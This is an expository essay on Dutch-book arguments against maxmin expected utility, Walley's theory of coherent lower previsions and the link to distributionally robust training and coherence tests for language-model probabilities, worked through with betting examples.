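# Sure-loss and Dutch-book arguments against maxmin expected utility, applied to trained predictors

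## Bets, worst-case values and robustly trained models

Maxmin expected utility (MEU) is a rule for choosing when the probabilities are in doubt. An agent that follows it computes the expected utility of each option under every distribution in a set, then picks the option whose lowest expected utility is highest. Economists derived the rule from axioms in the 1980s, as a model of people who dislike betting at unknown odds. Engineers use the same formula, with the sign reversed, to fit machine-learning models that should hold up when new data differ from the training data.

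An old argument against agents that lack a single probability distribution is that someone can offer them a Dutch book, a combination of bets on which they lose money whatever happens. Statisticians have disagreed since at least the 1960s about whether the argument works against agents with sets of probabilities. Robustly trained models complicate the question because their training uses the worst case, but it isn't obvious that anything afterwards does.

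### Prices that lose money for certain

A gamble is a payoff that depends on which state of the world is true. Payoffs are measured in units of utility, so a payoff twice as large is worth twice as much. The simplest gamble is a ticket on an event A, which pays 1 if A is true and 0 otherwise. Suppose an agent names a single price at which it is willing both to buy and to sell the ticket. The statistician Bruno de Finetti took this two-sided price to be the agent's probability for A.

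Suppose an agent is willing to either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow for 0.4, and a ticket that pays 1 if it doesn't rain for the same price. A bookmaker buys both tickets from the agent for 0.8. Exactly one of them will pay out, so the agent loses 0.2 whether or not it rains. If both prices were 0.6, the bookmaker would sell the agent both tickets instead and make the same 0.2. The agent avoids a sure loss only if the two prices add up to 1.

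The general result goes back to de Finetti's *La prévision* (1937). As Andrews states it in *Revealed Rationality* (2026), two-sided prices on a finite collection of events avoid every Dutch book if and only if they extend to a probability measure over all the events formed from the collection using "and", "or" and "not". The "if" matters as much as the "only if", because the threat of a Dutch book would be no reason to have proper probabilities if agents who had them were vulnerable too.

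How bad is a given set of prices? The raw size of the loss means little, since multiplying all the stakes by a constant makes it as large as one likes (for this reason *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats the test as a plain yes or no). Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, instead cap the total stake at 1 and compute the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee:

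$$\max_{\sum_i |b_i| \le 1} \; \min_{\omega} \; \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\bigr)$$

Here $p_i$ is the price on event $E_i$, $b_i$ is the bettor's stake (negative for a sale), $\omega$ is the state, and $\mathbf{1}_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if the event happens in that state and 0 if it doesn't. The largest profit the bookmaker can guarantee per unit staked equals the distance from the stated prices to the nearest valid probabilities, measured by the largest error on any one event. For the rain prices, the nearest valid probabilities are 0.5 and 0.5. Each price is off by 0.1, and the bookmaker makes 0.1 per unit staked (0.2 on two tickets).

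The Dutch-book argument does not predict that anyone will lose money. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out, the agent may never meet a clever bookmaker or may refuse to bet, and a bookmaker who took the opposite side of the same bets would give the agent a sure gain. Many defenders of the argument therefore treat the sure loss as a sign that the agent's prices are inconsistent. The theorem assumes that the agent buys and sells each bet at the same price. The statistician Cedric Smith dropped that assumption in 1961, and much depends on whether dropping it is legitimate.

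### Worst-case values

*Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) gives the best-known case for doing without single probabilities. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Many people prefer a bet on red to a bet on black, but also prefer a bet on "black or yellow" to a bet on "red or yellow". No single distribution fits both choices, because the first requires the probability of black to be below 1/3 and the second requires it to be above 1/3.

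In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that preferences satisfying a short list of axioms are exactly those that rank each option $f$ by

$$V(f) = \min_{P \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_P[u(f)]$$

where $u$ is a utility function and $C$ is a closed, convex set of probability distributions, the credal set. (For gambles, whose payoffs already are utilities, $u$ drops out.) In the urn, let $C$ contain every distribution that gives red 1/3 and black anything from 0 to 2/3. A ticket on red is then worth 1/3 and a ticket on black 0, while "black or yellow" is worth 2/3 and "red or yellow" 1/3. Ellsberg's pattern comes straight out.

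The two most important axioms are uncertainty aversion and certainty-independence. Uncertainty aversion requires that when an agent is indifferent between two options, any mixture of them is at least as good as either. Certainty-independence requires that the agent's ranking of two options stays the same when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same sure payoff. Ordinary expected utility requires this for mixing with any third option, including risky ones. Gilboa and Schmeidler used a framework where options pay out in lotteries with known odds. Casadesus-Masanell, Klibanoff and Ozdenoren (2000), in *Maxmin Expected Utility over Savage Acts with a Set of Priors*, later derived the same formula without building any probabilities into the options.

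Bets on rain illustrate uncertainty aversion. Let $C$ contain every probability of rain from 0.4 to 0.6. One ticket pays 1 if it rains, and another pays 1 if it doesn't. Each is worth 0.4, its lowest expected payoff over $C$. Half of each ticket pays 0.5 whether or not it rains, so the mixture is worth 0.5. The two whole tickets together always pay 1, so they are worth 1, although their separate values add up to 0.8.

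The bookmaker won 0.2 when those same numbers were used as prices, and could win 0.2 from an MEU agent that offered to both buy and sell tickets at its worst-case values. But the formula doesn't require the agent to make both offers, because $V$ ranks options, and offering to sell a ticket is a different option from offering to buy one.

### The same formula as a training objective

Ordinary training searches for the model parameters $\theta$ that minimise the average of some loss $\ell$ on the training data. Distributionally robust optimization (DRO) replaces the average by a worst case over a set $U$ of distributions:

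$$\min_{\theta} \; \max_{Q \in U} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)]$$

where $Z$ stands for a data point. In the survey by Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, $U$ goes by the name of ambiguity set, and there are two common ways to build one. Early work took all distributions with a given mean and variance, or other fixed moments. That lets in some wildly implausible distributions, so later work often takes all distributions within a certain distance of the observed data. The radius is adjustable, and at zero the problem collapses into ordinary training.

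A probabilistic predictor maps an input, say today's weather readings, to a distribution over possible answers, say 0.7 for rain and 0.3 for no rain. *Probabilistic Circuits as Reasoning Machines in Artificial Intelligence (Part I)* (Peharz, 2026) explains that if the loss is cross-entropy (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true answer), ordinary training estimates the conditional distribution of the answer given the input. Robust training changes the probabilities, but the user still gets one distribution per input, and the output does not include the set $U$.

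To see that the DRO and MEU formulas match, treat each parameter setting $\theta$ as an option that pays $-\ell(\theta, z)$ when the data point is $z$, and let the credal set be $U$. Then

$$V(\theta) = \min_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_Q[-\ell(\theta, Z)] = -\max_{Q \in U} \mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta, Z)]$$

so the $\theta$ with the highest worst-case utility is the $\theta$ with the lowest worst-case loss. Kuhn and colleagues accordingly count MEU among the theoretical underpinnings of DRO. *Aggregate then evaluate* (2025) describes DRO as an extension of MEU, since one can put other statistics in place of the expectation.

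A training objective does not by itself supply a preference over bets. Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem concerns an agent who ranks all options, including every bet anyone might offer, whereas a training run picks one parameter setting $\theta$ from a single menu. That choice does not rank a ticket on rain against a sure 0.45. $U$ also need not represent anybody's opinion about the world, since an engineer may set its radius to whatever performs best on held-out data. Somebody still has to decide whether to post an output of 0.7 as a two-sided price, to quote a lower price for buying and a higher one for selling, or to feed it into some further calculation.

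*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) illustrates the gap with an example that involves no worst case. Two writers contribute equal shares of a corpus. One always asserts a claim, the other always denies it, and the style of a passage correctly identifies its writer 60% of the time. A language model that fits this corpus perfectly gives the claim a probability of 0.6 when the question is phrased in the asserting writer's style and 0.4 when it is phrased in the other's. A trader can buy a ticket on the claim at 0.4 under one phrasing, sell it at 0.6 under the other, and keep 0.2 whether or not the claim is true. Yet both answers are correct conditional probabilities for that corpus. The sure loss arises only when an operator declares the two phrasings to be the same question and takes bets on both, so Dragonevskiy describes the defect as a mismatch between what training rewards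 and what the deployed system is for.

### Three grades of exploitability

"Exploitable" can mean at least three things, and the arguments about MEU do not all aim at the same one.

The most serious is a sure loss, where the transactions an agent accepts add up to less than zero in every state. The agent that sold its rain and no-rain tickets for 0.4 each suffered one.

A dominated choice pays less in every state than another available choice, though it may still make a profit. Vicig and Seidenfeld (2011), in *Bruno de Finetti and Imprecision*, retell an example that de Finetti and Leonard Savage published in 1962. There are 100 tickets on A, priced at €1, €2 and so on up to €100, and 100 tickets on not-A at the same prices. Each winning ticket pays €100. An agent with a single probability of 0.63 for A buys 63 tickets on A and 37 on not-A. An agent with an interval from 0.53 to 0.73, who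 buys only the tickets that look acceptable across the whole interval, buys 53 and 27. The second agent makes a profit in either case (€3,491 if A, €891 if not), but always €90 less than the first.

Vicig and Seidenfeld object to the buying rule in the example, and their objection seems right, since the rule judges each ticket alone. The twenty tickets that the interval agent did not buy would have cost €910 together and returned €1,000 for certain, so an MEU agent comparing whole bundles would have bought them.

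The mildest grade of loss is an expected loss to an informed counterparty, someone whose probabilities are closer to the true frequencies. In a town where it rains on 70% of days, an agent offers to buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if it rains, and another that pays 1 if it doesn't, at a price of 0.5 each. The agent loses an average of 0.2 on each rain ticket sold to a visitor who knows the climate, although the visitor loses on dry days.

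If the agent could have refused to bet, a sure loss is also a dominated choice, since refusing pays 0 in every state. A dominated choice need not be a sure loss, as the €90 case shows. Satisfying the conditions of de Finetti's theorem does not protect an agent from expected losses. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by exactly 150%. Anyone can expect to win money from this forecaster, even though nobody can make a Dutch book against them.

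Their experiments also suggest that models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in how much they would lose to a bettor who exploits their incoherence. They asked fifteen language models for probabilities of next-day stock returns. The profit that a bettor could guarantee varied about a hundredfold between models, from 0.002 to 0.199 per unit staked, while Brier scores (the mean squared error of the probabilities, so lower is better) ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The two rankings agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, so incoherence was a decent sign of which of these models were less accurate, but a poor guide to how much less accurate they were.

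### The demand for a single distribution

Machine-learning researchers have adopted the Dutch book as a standard for their own systems. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, Farquhar (2022) concedes that a person might rationally refuse to name a price for a bet and then let strangers choose which side to take. But he worries that a deployed system whose numbers violate the laws of probability may meet adversaries who can arrange something equivalent to the bookmaker's game, and that its makers would have trouble proving that they can't.

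In *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) turn the Dutch-book argument into a test. They treat a language model's confidence in an answer as the fair price of a contract that pays $1 if the answer is correct. They then check whether any single probability measure fits the model's confidences across all questions, and often none does. For example, answering a two-step question correctly entails answering its second step correctly. Yet with one method of estimating confidence, the main model they tested was more confident about the whole question than about the second step alone (with the first step's answer supplied) in 31% of cases.

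In *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models*, Reason, Shirvaikar and colleagues (2026) apply the sure-loss argument to predictions a model makes at different times. They consider a model whose current prediction differs from the average of its predictions after more data, weighting the possible data by the model's own probabilities. If the difference is $D$ in total variation (the largest gap in the probability of any event), a bettor can extract up to $D/(1+D)$ of the model's starting wealth for certain, or about 9% when $D$ is 0.1. The paper adds that this concerns internal consistency and doesn't show that either prediction is inaccurate.

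Peharz states the demand in its most general form, that the betting strategy of any agent, human or artificial, must correspond to some probability distribution, or the agent will accept some Dutch book. Taken literally, this means every MEU agent is open to a Dutch book, because no distribution produces Ellsberg's pattern. Andrews more carefully notes that full expected utility rules out ambiguity aversion, which some people might want in a system facing real uncertainty, and that MEU has its own axioms, which impose a weaker standard of rationality.

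The two positions can't both be right about what happens when an MEU agent starts to trade. Even if Peharz's position is right about agents, it may not apply to robustly trained models, which output a single distribution for each input. Does using a worst-case criterion, whether in the agent's choices or only in training, make a predictor exploitable? If it does, is the damage a sure loss, a dominated choice, or just an expected loss to someone who knows more?

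## Walley's conditions for prices that avoid sure loss

In 1961, Smith proposed letting an agent name two prices for a gamble, a lower one for buying and a higher one for selling. Wheeler (2021), in *Comment*, recalls that de Finetti and Savage rejected the idea within a year. Williams nevertheless extended de Finetti's mathematics to such prices in 1975, and the statistician Peter Walley developed the theory in a 1991 book, *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities*. Walley's conditions determine exactly which lists of prices are open to a Dutch book. An MEU agent's worst-case values are not open to one, provided the agent uses them only as buying prices.

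### Two prices for one gamble

The lower prevision of a gamble $f$, written $\underline{P}(f)$, is the supremum of the prices at which the agent will buy $f$. An agent whose lower prevision is 5 will buy at 4.99, but the definition leaves open whether it will buy at exactly 5. (Nothing below turns on this, since a sure loss survives a small enough change in the prices.)

The upper prevision $\overline{P}(f)$ is the infimum of the prices at which the agent will sell $f$. It needs no theory of its own. Selling $f$ for 6 leaves the agent with $6 - f$, and so does buying $-f$ for $-6$, so

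$$\overline{P}(f) = -\underline{P}(-f).$$

Selling a rain ticket for 0.6 has the same results as buying a no-rain ticket for 0.4. An agent that buys either ticket for 0.4 therefore also sells either for 0.6, and it doesn't trade at prices in between.

In *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions*, Miranda derives the conditions on such prices from three assumptions. The agent refuses any transaction that loses in every state. If it accepts a transaction, it also accepts any other that pays more in every state. It also accepts sums and positive multiples of transactions that it accepts. The last assumption is the most demanding, because someone who accepts a €10 bet may refuse a thousand of them. For this reason, the theory measures payoffs in utility. If payoffs are in money, the assumption is reasonable only when the stakes are small compared with the agent's wealth.

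### Avoiding sure loss

A list of buying prices avoids sure loss if, for every finite choice of gambles $f_1, \dots, f_n$ from the list and all stakes $\lambda_i \ge 0$,

$$\sup_{\omega} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \bigl(f_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(f_i)\bigr) \ge 0.$$

Each bracket is the agent's net gain from buying one unit of $f_i$ at its stated price. If the supremum were negative, the purchases would lose money in every state. The stakes can't be negative, because a negative stake would be a sale at the buying price, and the agent has not offered to sell at that price.

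Martin (2022), in *Imprecise-Probabilistic Foundations of Statistics*, illustrates the condition with a ball drawn from a bag of blue, green and red balls. Two gambles depend on the colour:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| $f$ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| $g$ | 9 | 0 | 5 |
| $f + g$ | 9 | 10 | 10 |

An agent that believes the bag holds no blue balls could reasonably pay 5 for $f$. Suppose it also pays 6 for $g$. It has then spent 11 on two gambles that together never return more than 10, so it loses 2 if the ball is blue and 1 otherwise. Neither price looks foolish alone, since $f$ can pay 10 and $g$ can pay 9.

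Lowering the price of $g$ to 4 removes the sure loss. Buying one of each gamble now costs 9, so the agent breaks even on blue and gains 1 on green or red. Buying other amounts cannot produce a sure loss either, because each gamble pays 5 on red and costs at most 5. The same holds for any price of $g$ up to 5. Above 5, the pair costs more than 10 and the sure loss returns.

Commercial bookmakers sell bets but don't buy them, so their prices are one-sided. Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019), in *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability*, apply the condition to football odds. Odds of 3/4 on a home win mean that a customer who stakes 4 either loses it or gets back 7, so the bookmaker is selling a ticket that pays 1 on a home win for 4/7. In one of their examples, which also has odds of 13/5 on a draw and 16/5 on a defeat, the three selling prices are 0.571, 0.278 and 0.238,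 which add up to 1.087. The bookmaker avoids sure loss exactly when this sum is at least 1, because a customer who buys all three tickets always gets back 1.

The same researchers checked actual odds and found that the odds alone avoided sure loss, but that free coupons, which give new customers a stake to bet with, let some customers lock in a profit. A coupon adds another gamble to those the bookmaker has agreed to accept. The test applies to all these gambles together, so one generous offer can expose the bookmaker to a sure loss even if the original prices avoided it.

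### What coherence adds

Suppose the agent buys $f$ for 5 and $g$ for 4, and asks 6 to sell $g$. Its net gains are:

| | Blue | Green | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy $f$ for 5 | −5 | 5 | 0 |
| Buy $g$ for 4 | 5 | −4 | 1 |
| Sell $g$ for 6 | −3 | 6 | 1 |
| Sell $g$ for 5 | −4 | 5 | 0 |

None of the trades the agent accepts loses money on red, so there is no sure loss. But the agent is willing to buy $f$ for 5, and selling $g$ for 5 pays at least as much in every state. It should therefore be willing to sell $g$ for 5, so its asking price of 6 is too high.

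Walley's second condition, coherence, catches this kind of mistake. It requires that for all gambles $f_0, f_1, \dots, f_n$ on the list and all stakes $\lambda_0, \dots, \lambda_n \ge 0$,

$$\sup_{\omega} \Bigl[\, \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \bigl(f_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(f_i)\bigr) - \lambda_0 \bigl(f_0(\omega) - \underline{P}(f_0)\bigr) \Bigr] \ge 0.$$

The new term represents a sale of one gamble, $f_0$, at the agent's own buying price. The agent never offered to make this sale, and the term only tests whether the price of $f_0$ is too low. If avoiding sure loss holds but coherence fails, the purchases in the sum have a lower net return in every state than $\lambda_0$ units of $f_0$ bought at a price slightly above $\underline{P}(f_0)$, so anyone who accepts the purchases should also accept $f_0$ at that higher price.

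In the example, $f_0$ is $-g$ with a stated buying price of $-6$, so the bracket equals $f + g - 11$. The same sum produced the sure loss earlier, when the agent was buying $g$ for 6, but here the agent is only refusing to sell $g$ for less than 6.

The agent's incoherence exposes it to a dominated choice rather than a sure loss. Suppose one stranger offers to sell the agent $f$ for 5 and another offers to buy $g$ from it for 5.50. The agent buys $f$ and refuses to sell $g$, for a net result of −5, 5 or 0. If it had sold $g$ and not bought $f$, it would have got −3.50, 5.50 or 0.50, which is better whatever the colour. The same construction works for any incoherent list of prices that avoids sure loss.

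Miranda (2012), in *Coherent lower previsions*, runs both tests on tickets for the winner of a tennis tournament. Buying prices of 0.45 for Federer, 0.20 for Nadal, 0.35 for Djokovic and 0.05 for anyone else add up to 1.05, a sure loss of 0.05. Cutting Nadal to 0.15 and Djokovic to 0.30 removes the sure loss. But the agent also asks 0.25 for a ticket on Nadal, although it would pay 0.80 for the other three tickets together. Buying those three at that price has the same results as selling the Nadal ticket for 0.20, so the asking price of 0.25 is too high.

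### The envelope theorems

Both conditions have an equivalent in terms of probabilities. Wheeler credits Smith with the first version of the result and Walley with the full one:

1. Buying prices avoid sure loss if and only if some probability distribution gives every gamble on the list an expected value at least as high as its price.
2. Buying prices are coherent if and only if there is a credal set over which the lowest expected value of each gamble equals its price. (The prices are then the "lower envelope" of the set.)

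The proofs are short when there are finitely many states and gambles. Half of the first theorem is immediate. If a distribution $p$ gives every gamble an expected value at least equal to its price, then every combination of purchases has a non-negative expected gain under $p$, so its gain can't be negative in every state.

For the other half, treat each gamble as a vector with one coordinate per state. The net gains from all combinations of purchases form a convex cone $K$. The vectors with only negative coordinates form another convex set, $N$. If the prices avoid sure loss, $K$ and $N$ don't overlap, so a plane through the origin separates them. That is, some non-zero vector $p$ satisfies $p \cdot x \ge 0$ for every $x$ in $K$ and $p \cdot y \le 0$ for every $y$ in $N$. No coordinate of $p$ can be negative, because a $y$ with a huge loss in that coordinate would then make $p \cdot y$ positive.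 Dividing $p$ by the sum of its coordinates turns it into a probability distribution. Since $f_i - \underline{P}(f_i)$ belongs to $K$, its expectation under $p$ is at least 0, so $\mathbb{E}_p[f_i] \ge \underline{P}(f_i)$.

The second theorem follows from the first. If the prices are coherent, then for any gamble $f_0$ on the list, adding an offer to sell $f_0$ at $\underline{P}(f_0)$ gives a longer list that still avoids sure loss. By the first theorem, some $p$ fits this longer list. The expected value of $f_0$ under $p$ is at least $\underline{P}(f_0)$ because of the original price and at most $\underline{P}(f_0)$ because of the added sale, so it equals $\underline{P}(f_0)$. Repeating this for each gamble gives a set of distributions under which each gamble's lowest expected value is its price.

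Conversely, suppose the prices are the lower envelope of a credal set. Take the distribution in the set that gives $f_0$ its lowest expected value. Under it, selling $f_0$ has an expected gain of 0 and each purchase has an expected gain of at least 0, so the total gain can't be negative in every state.

The proof also shows why Walley allows only one sale. In *2-coherent and 2-convex Conditional Lower Previsions*, Pelessoni and Vicig (2016) present this limit as what separates Walley's betting scheme from de Finetti's, in which the bettor may sell any number of gambles back at their buying prices. Unlimited sales require one distribution to match every price, while a single sale allows each gamble's price to be matched by a different distribution.

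For the prices 5 and 4 in the coloured-ball example, the credal set contains every distribution that gives $f$ an expected value of at least 5 and $g$ at least 4. It is a region with four corners:

| Blue | Green | Red | Expected $f$ | Expected $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 5 | 4.5 |
| 4/9 | 5/9 | 0 | 5.56 | 4 |

The lowest values in the last two columns are 5 and 4, as the second theorem requires. The highest are 6 and 5, which are the selling prices that the buying prices imply. No single distribution gives $f$ exactly 5 and $g$ exactly 4, yet nobody can make a Dutch book against these prices. Peharz's claim that every safe betting strategy must correspond to a probability distribution therefore needs weakening. When an agent only buys at its stated prices, some distribution has to lie on or above all of them, but it doesn't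 have to produce them. (If two agents pool their lists, the combined list is safe only if their credal sets share a distribution.)

Walley (1999), in *Towards a Unified Theory of Imprecise Probability*, defines coherence by the envelope property. Coherent prices on all gambles correspond one to one with closed, convex credal sets, so starting from the prices is mathematically equivalent to starting from the probabilities.

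### Checking and repairing a price list

Testing every combination of stakes by hand is hopeless, but a computer can do it with a linear program. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, minimise a number $\alpha$ over stakes $\lambda_i \ge 0$, subject to

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \bigl(f_i(\omega) - \underline{P}(f_i)\bigr) \le \alpha \quad \text{for every state } \omega.$$

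The minimum is 0 if the prices avoid sure loss. Otherwise it is minus infinity, because the stakes have no upper limit, so the search can stop at the first negative value it finds. The program's dual, a second linear program whose solution certifies the first, searches for a distribution under which no purchase has a negative expected gain. The check therefore produces evidence whether or not the prices avoid sure loss. For the prices 5 and 6, stakes of 1 and 1 give $\alpha = -1$ and form a Dutch book. For 5 and 4, the distribution that puts all probability on red proves that no Dutch book exists.

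A further calculation, natural extension, gives the price that a list implies for any other gamble $h$:

$$\underline{E}(h) = \sup\Bigl\{\mu : h - \mu \ge \sum_i \lambda_i \bigl(f_i - \underline{P}(f_i)\bigr) \text{ for some } \lambda_i \ge 0\Bigr\}.$$

An agent should pay $\mu$ for $h$ if doing so nets at least as much in every state as purchases it already accepts. Miranda adds a third gamble, $h$, to the example, which pays 4 on blue, 2 on green and 3 on red (in thousands of euros). Buying a fifth of a unit of $g$ at its price of 4 nets 1 on blue, −0.8 on green and 0.2 on red. Buying $h$ for 2.8 nets 1.2, −0.8 and 0.2, which is never worse, so the agent should pay at least 2.8. The credal set gives the same price, since 2.8 is the lowest expected value of $h$ at its four corners.

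Natural extension corrects incoherent prices for gambles already on the list. It lowers the asking price for $g$ from 6 to 5 and leaves the buying prices of 5 and 4 unchanged. The result is always the most cautious coherent list under which every original offer still stands. In *Possibilistic inferential models*, Martin (2025) quotes Walley's view that natural extension is "the basic constructive step in statistical reasoning".

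It can't repair a sure loss. If the list contains one, the formula gives an infinite price for every gamble, because a large enough sure loss is worse than buying anything at any price. Someone has to withdraw or lower an offer first. In the example, the agent could have lowered its price for $g$ to 5 or less, or lowered its price for $f$ instead, and the theory doesn't determine which.

Natural extension also can't recover information that the price list left out. Walley describes a fan who judges that a home win is no more likely than not, that a win is at least as likely as a draw, and that a draw is at least as likely as a defeat. These judgments put the probability of a win between 1/3 and 1/2, a draw between 1/4 and 1/2, and a defeat between 0 and 1/3. Consider a gamble that pays 1 on a win and −1 on a draw. Its lowest expected value is 0, because the fan judges a win at least as likely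 as a draw. Someone who knew only the three intervals would get −1/6, because the intervals allow 1/3 for a win and 1/2 for a draw. Anyone who records only a range for each outcome and discards the credal set will get needlessly cautious prices for other gambles.

### Prices after new evidence

When evidence arrives, an agent with a credal set needs a rule for revising its prices, and some well-known rules bring back the sure loss. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, show this with the three prisoners puzzle. One of A, B and C, chosen at random, will receive parole, and the other two will die. A asks the guard to name B or C as someone who will die, and the guard answers truthfully. The guard has only one possible answer if B or C has parole but can name either if A has it, and A doesn't know how the guard would choose.

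Let $\delta$ be the probability that the guard names B if A has parole. Once the guard has named B, A's chance is $\delta/(1+\delta)$, which lies anywhere from 0 to 1/2. Three rules deal with the unknown $\delta$ differently:

- Dempster's rule divides the highest probability that A has parole and the guard names B (1/3) by the highest probability that the guard names B (2/3). The result is 1/2.
- The geometric rule divides the corresponding lowest probabilities, 0 and 1/3. The result is 0.
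- The generalized Bayes rule conditions every distribution in the credal set on the evidence, which is also known as prior-by-prior updating. The result is the whole interval from 0 to 1/2.

By symmetry, each rule gives the same result if the guard names C. An agent that uses Dempster's rule therefore values a ticket on A's parole at 1/3 today and knows it will value it at 1/2 tomorrow. It would sell the ticket for 0.35 today and buy one for 0.45 tomorrow, losing 0.10 whoever gets parole. With the geometric rule, it would buy for 0.30 today and sell for 0.05 tomorrow. Dempster's rule in effect assumes that the guard was certain to name B if he named B and certain to name C if he named C, which can't both be true of the same guard.

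The generalized Bayes rule avoids this problem. Take the distribution $P$ in the credal set that gives an event its lowest probability. Under $P$, that probability is an average of the conditional probabilities after each possible piece of evidence, and each of these is at least as high as the lowest conditional probability for that evidence. So the lowest conditional probabilities can't all exceed today's lowest probability, and therefore can't all exceed today's highest. The same argument in reverse rules out a guaranteed fall. But under this rule, A's chance goes from exactly 1/3 to anywhere between 0 and 1/2, whatever the guard answers.

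Gong and Meng add that a guaranteed shift is unacceptable when the numbers are prices, but may be harmless when they only describe an inference, as a confidence interval does. Wheeler treats avoiding sure loss as fundamental and would use Dempster's rule and the geometric rule only in special cases where they are safe.

### Worst-case values as buying prices

An MEU agent that holds no other bets will buy $f$ at a price $\mu$ if $V(f - \mu) \ge 0$. Subtracting a constant lowers every expected value by that constant, so the highest price the agent will pay is $V(f)$. Since $V(f)$ is the lowest expected value of $f$ over the credal set, the second envelope theorem implies that MEU values used as buying prices are coherent. The matching selling price is the highest expected value of $f$ over the same set.

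One can also check this without the theorem. When the agent has a price for every gamble, Miranda reduces coherence to three requirements. The agent must pay at least a gamble's lowest payoff, pay twice as much for twice the gamble (and likewise for other positive multiples), and pay at least as much for two gambles together as for the two separately. Worst-case values meet the third requirement because the worst distribution for one gamble need not be the worst for the other. For example, the rain tickets were worth 0.4 each and 1 together.

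This protects the agent from sure loss, but the requirement is easy to meet. Every credal set produces coherent buying prices, even the set of all distributions, for which the agent never pays more than the lowest possible payoff. Worst-case expectations over a DRO ambiguity set would also qualify if they were computed and used only as buying prices. Coherence doesn't make the credal set accurate, so the agent can still lose on average to someone who knows more.

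Coherence also concerns only which trades an agent accepts when the alternative is to do nothing. In Walley's theory, an agent prefers $X$ to $Y$ if it would accept the gamble $X - Y$, which means receiving $X and giving up $Y$. This leaves many pairs unranked. In Ellsberg's urn, the expected value of receiving a ticket on red and giving up a ticket on black can be as low as −1/3, and so can that of the reverse trade. An MEU agent that holds neither ticket therefore refuses both trades. If it must pick one of the tickets, though, it takes red, because the lowest expected value is 1/3 for red and 0 for black.

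Walley regards the gaps as an advantage because they let an agent be undecided when it knows too little. MEU fills them with its own ranking. Wheeler points out that several decision rules are compatible with the same credal set and that none is unequivocally best. Coherent buying prices therefore don't guarantee that an MEU agent will choose well when it must act, or when one choice determines which others come later.

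## Why the classical Dutch book does not reach a maxmin chooser

According to de Finetti's argument, anyone whose prices violate the laws of probability will accept bets that lose for certain. An MEU agent's worst-case values do violate those laws, since the values of a ticket and its opposite can add up to less than 1, yet they are safe as buying prices. So the argument must assume something that isn't true of an MEU agent. It makes five assumptions:

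1. The agent has one price for each gamble, at which it will either buy or sell.
2. If it accepts each of several bets singly, it also accepts them together.
3. Its utility is linear in the payoffs.
4. The value it puts on a bet does not depend on the bets it already holds.
5. An agent that is open to a sure loss is irrational.

An MEU agent has linear utility by construction, and it can agree that accepting a sure loss would be irrational. But it does not have a single price for each gamble, and the value it assigns to a gamble depends on what it already holds. If it would accept each of several bets on its own, whether it would accept them all together depends on its starting position.

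### One price or two

Suppose the credal set contains every probability of A from 0.3 to 0.5. A ticket that pays 1 if A is true has a worst-case expected value of 0.3. The probability of not-A runs from 0.5 to 0.7, so the same ticket on not-A has a worst-case expected value of 0.5. A bookmaker who could buy both tickets from the agent at those values would pay 0.8 and collect 1, and the agent would lose 0.2 whether or not A is true.

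But the agent won't sell at those values. When it holds nothing, its minimum selling price for a ticket is the ticket's highest expected value over the credal set, so it asks at least 0.5 for the ticket on A and at least 0.7 for the ticket on not-A. A bookmaker who bought both would pay at least 1.2 for tickets that together return 1.

*Dutch Book Arguments and Imprecise Probabilities* (Bradley 2012) makes the single price an explicit premise, called Complementarity. Under this premise, for any event and price, the agent must either weakly prefer buying the ticket at that price to selling it, or weakly prefer selling it to buying it. The theorem's other premises are Dominance (a bet that pays at least as much in every state is at least as good), Transitivity, and Package (if each bet in one collection is at least as good as its counterpart in another, the first collection is at least as good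 as the second).

Bradley rejects Complementarity when the odds are unknown. In his example, an urn holds 100 marbles, of which 30 are red and the rest are yellow or blue in unknown proportion. A very cautious agent might pay nothing for a ticket on yellow or a ticket on blue. Under Complementarity, it should then be happy to pay 0.9 for a ticket on not-yellow and 0.9 for one on not-blue. If it also pays 0.6 for not-red, it has spent 2.4 on three tickets, exactly two of which will pay out, so it loses 0.4 whatever the colour. Bradley argues that an agent may refuse to bet on yellow because the evidence is against yellow, in which case betting against it makes sense, or because there is hardly any evidence. He proves that without Complementarity, the agent's highest buying prices need only behave like lower probabilities. The prices of tickets on two incompatible events can then add up to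 less than the price of a ticket on "one or the other", but not to more.

This diagnosis fits Walley's undecided agent better than it fits an MEU agent. $V$ ranks every pair of options, including the two sides of a bet, so an MEU agent satisfies Complementarity as Bradley states it. It violates the Package premise instead, and doing so can be expensive if the agent isn't allowed to refuse bets.

Suppose an urn holds red, yellow and blue marbles, and the credal set contains every distribution over the three colours. For each colour, the agent must either buy or sell, at 0.45, a ticket that pays 1 if a marble of that colour is drawn. Buying the red ticket loses at most 0.45 and selling it loses at most 0.55, so the agent buys. It does the same for yellow and blue. It has then paid 1.35 for tickets that return exactly 1, a sure loss of 0.35. Selling all three would have made a sure gain of 0.35.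 The agent still buys at each step if it takes account of the tickets it already holds, because buying still has the better worst case. It would sell only if it compared buying all three tickets with selling all three, or planned all three choices in advance.

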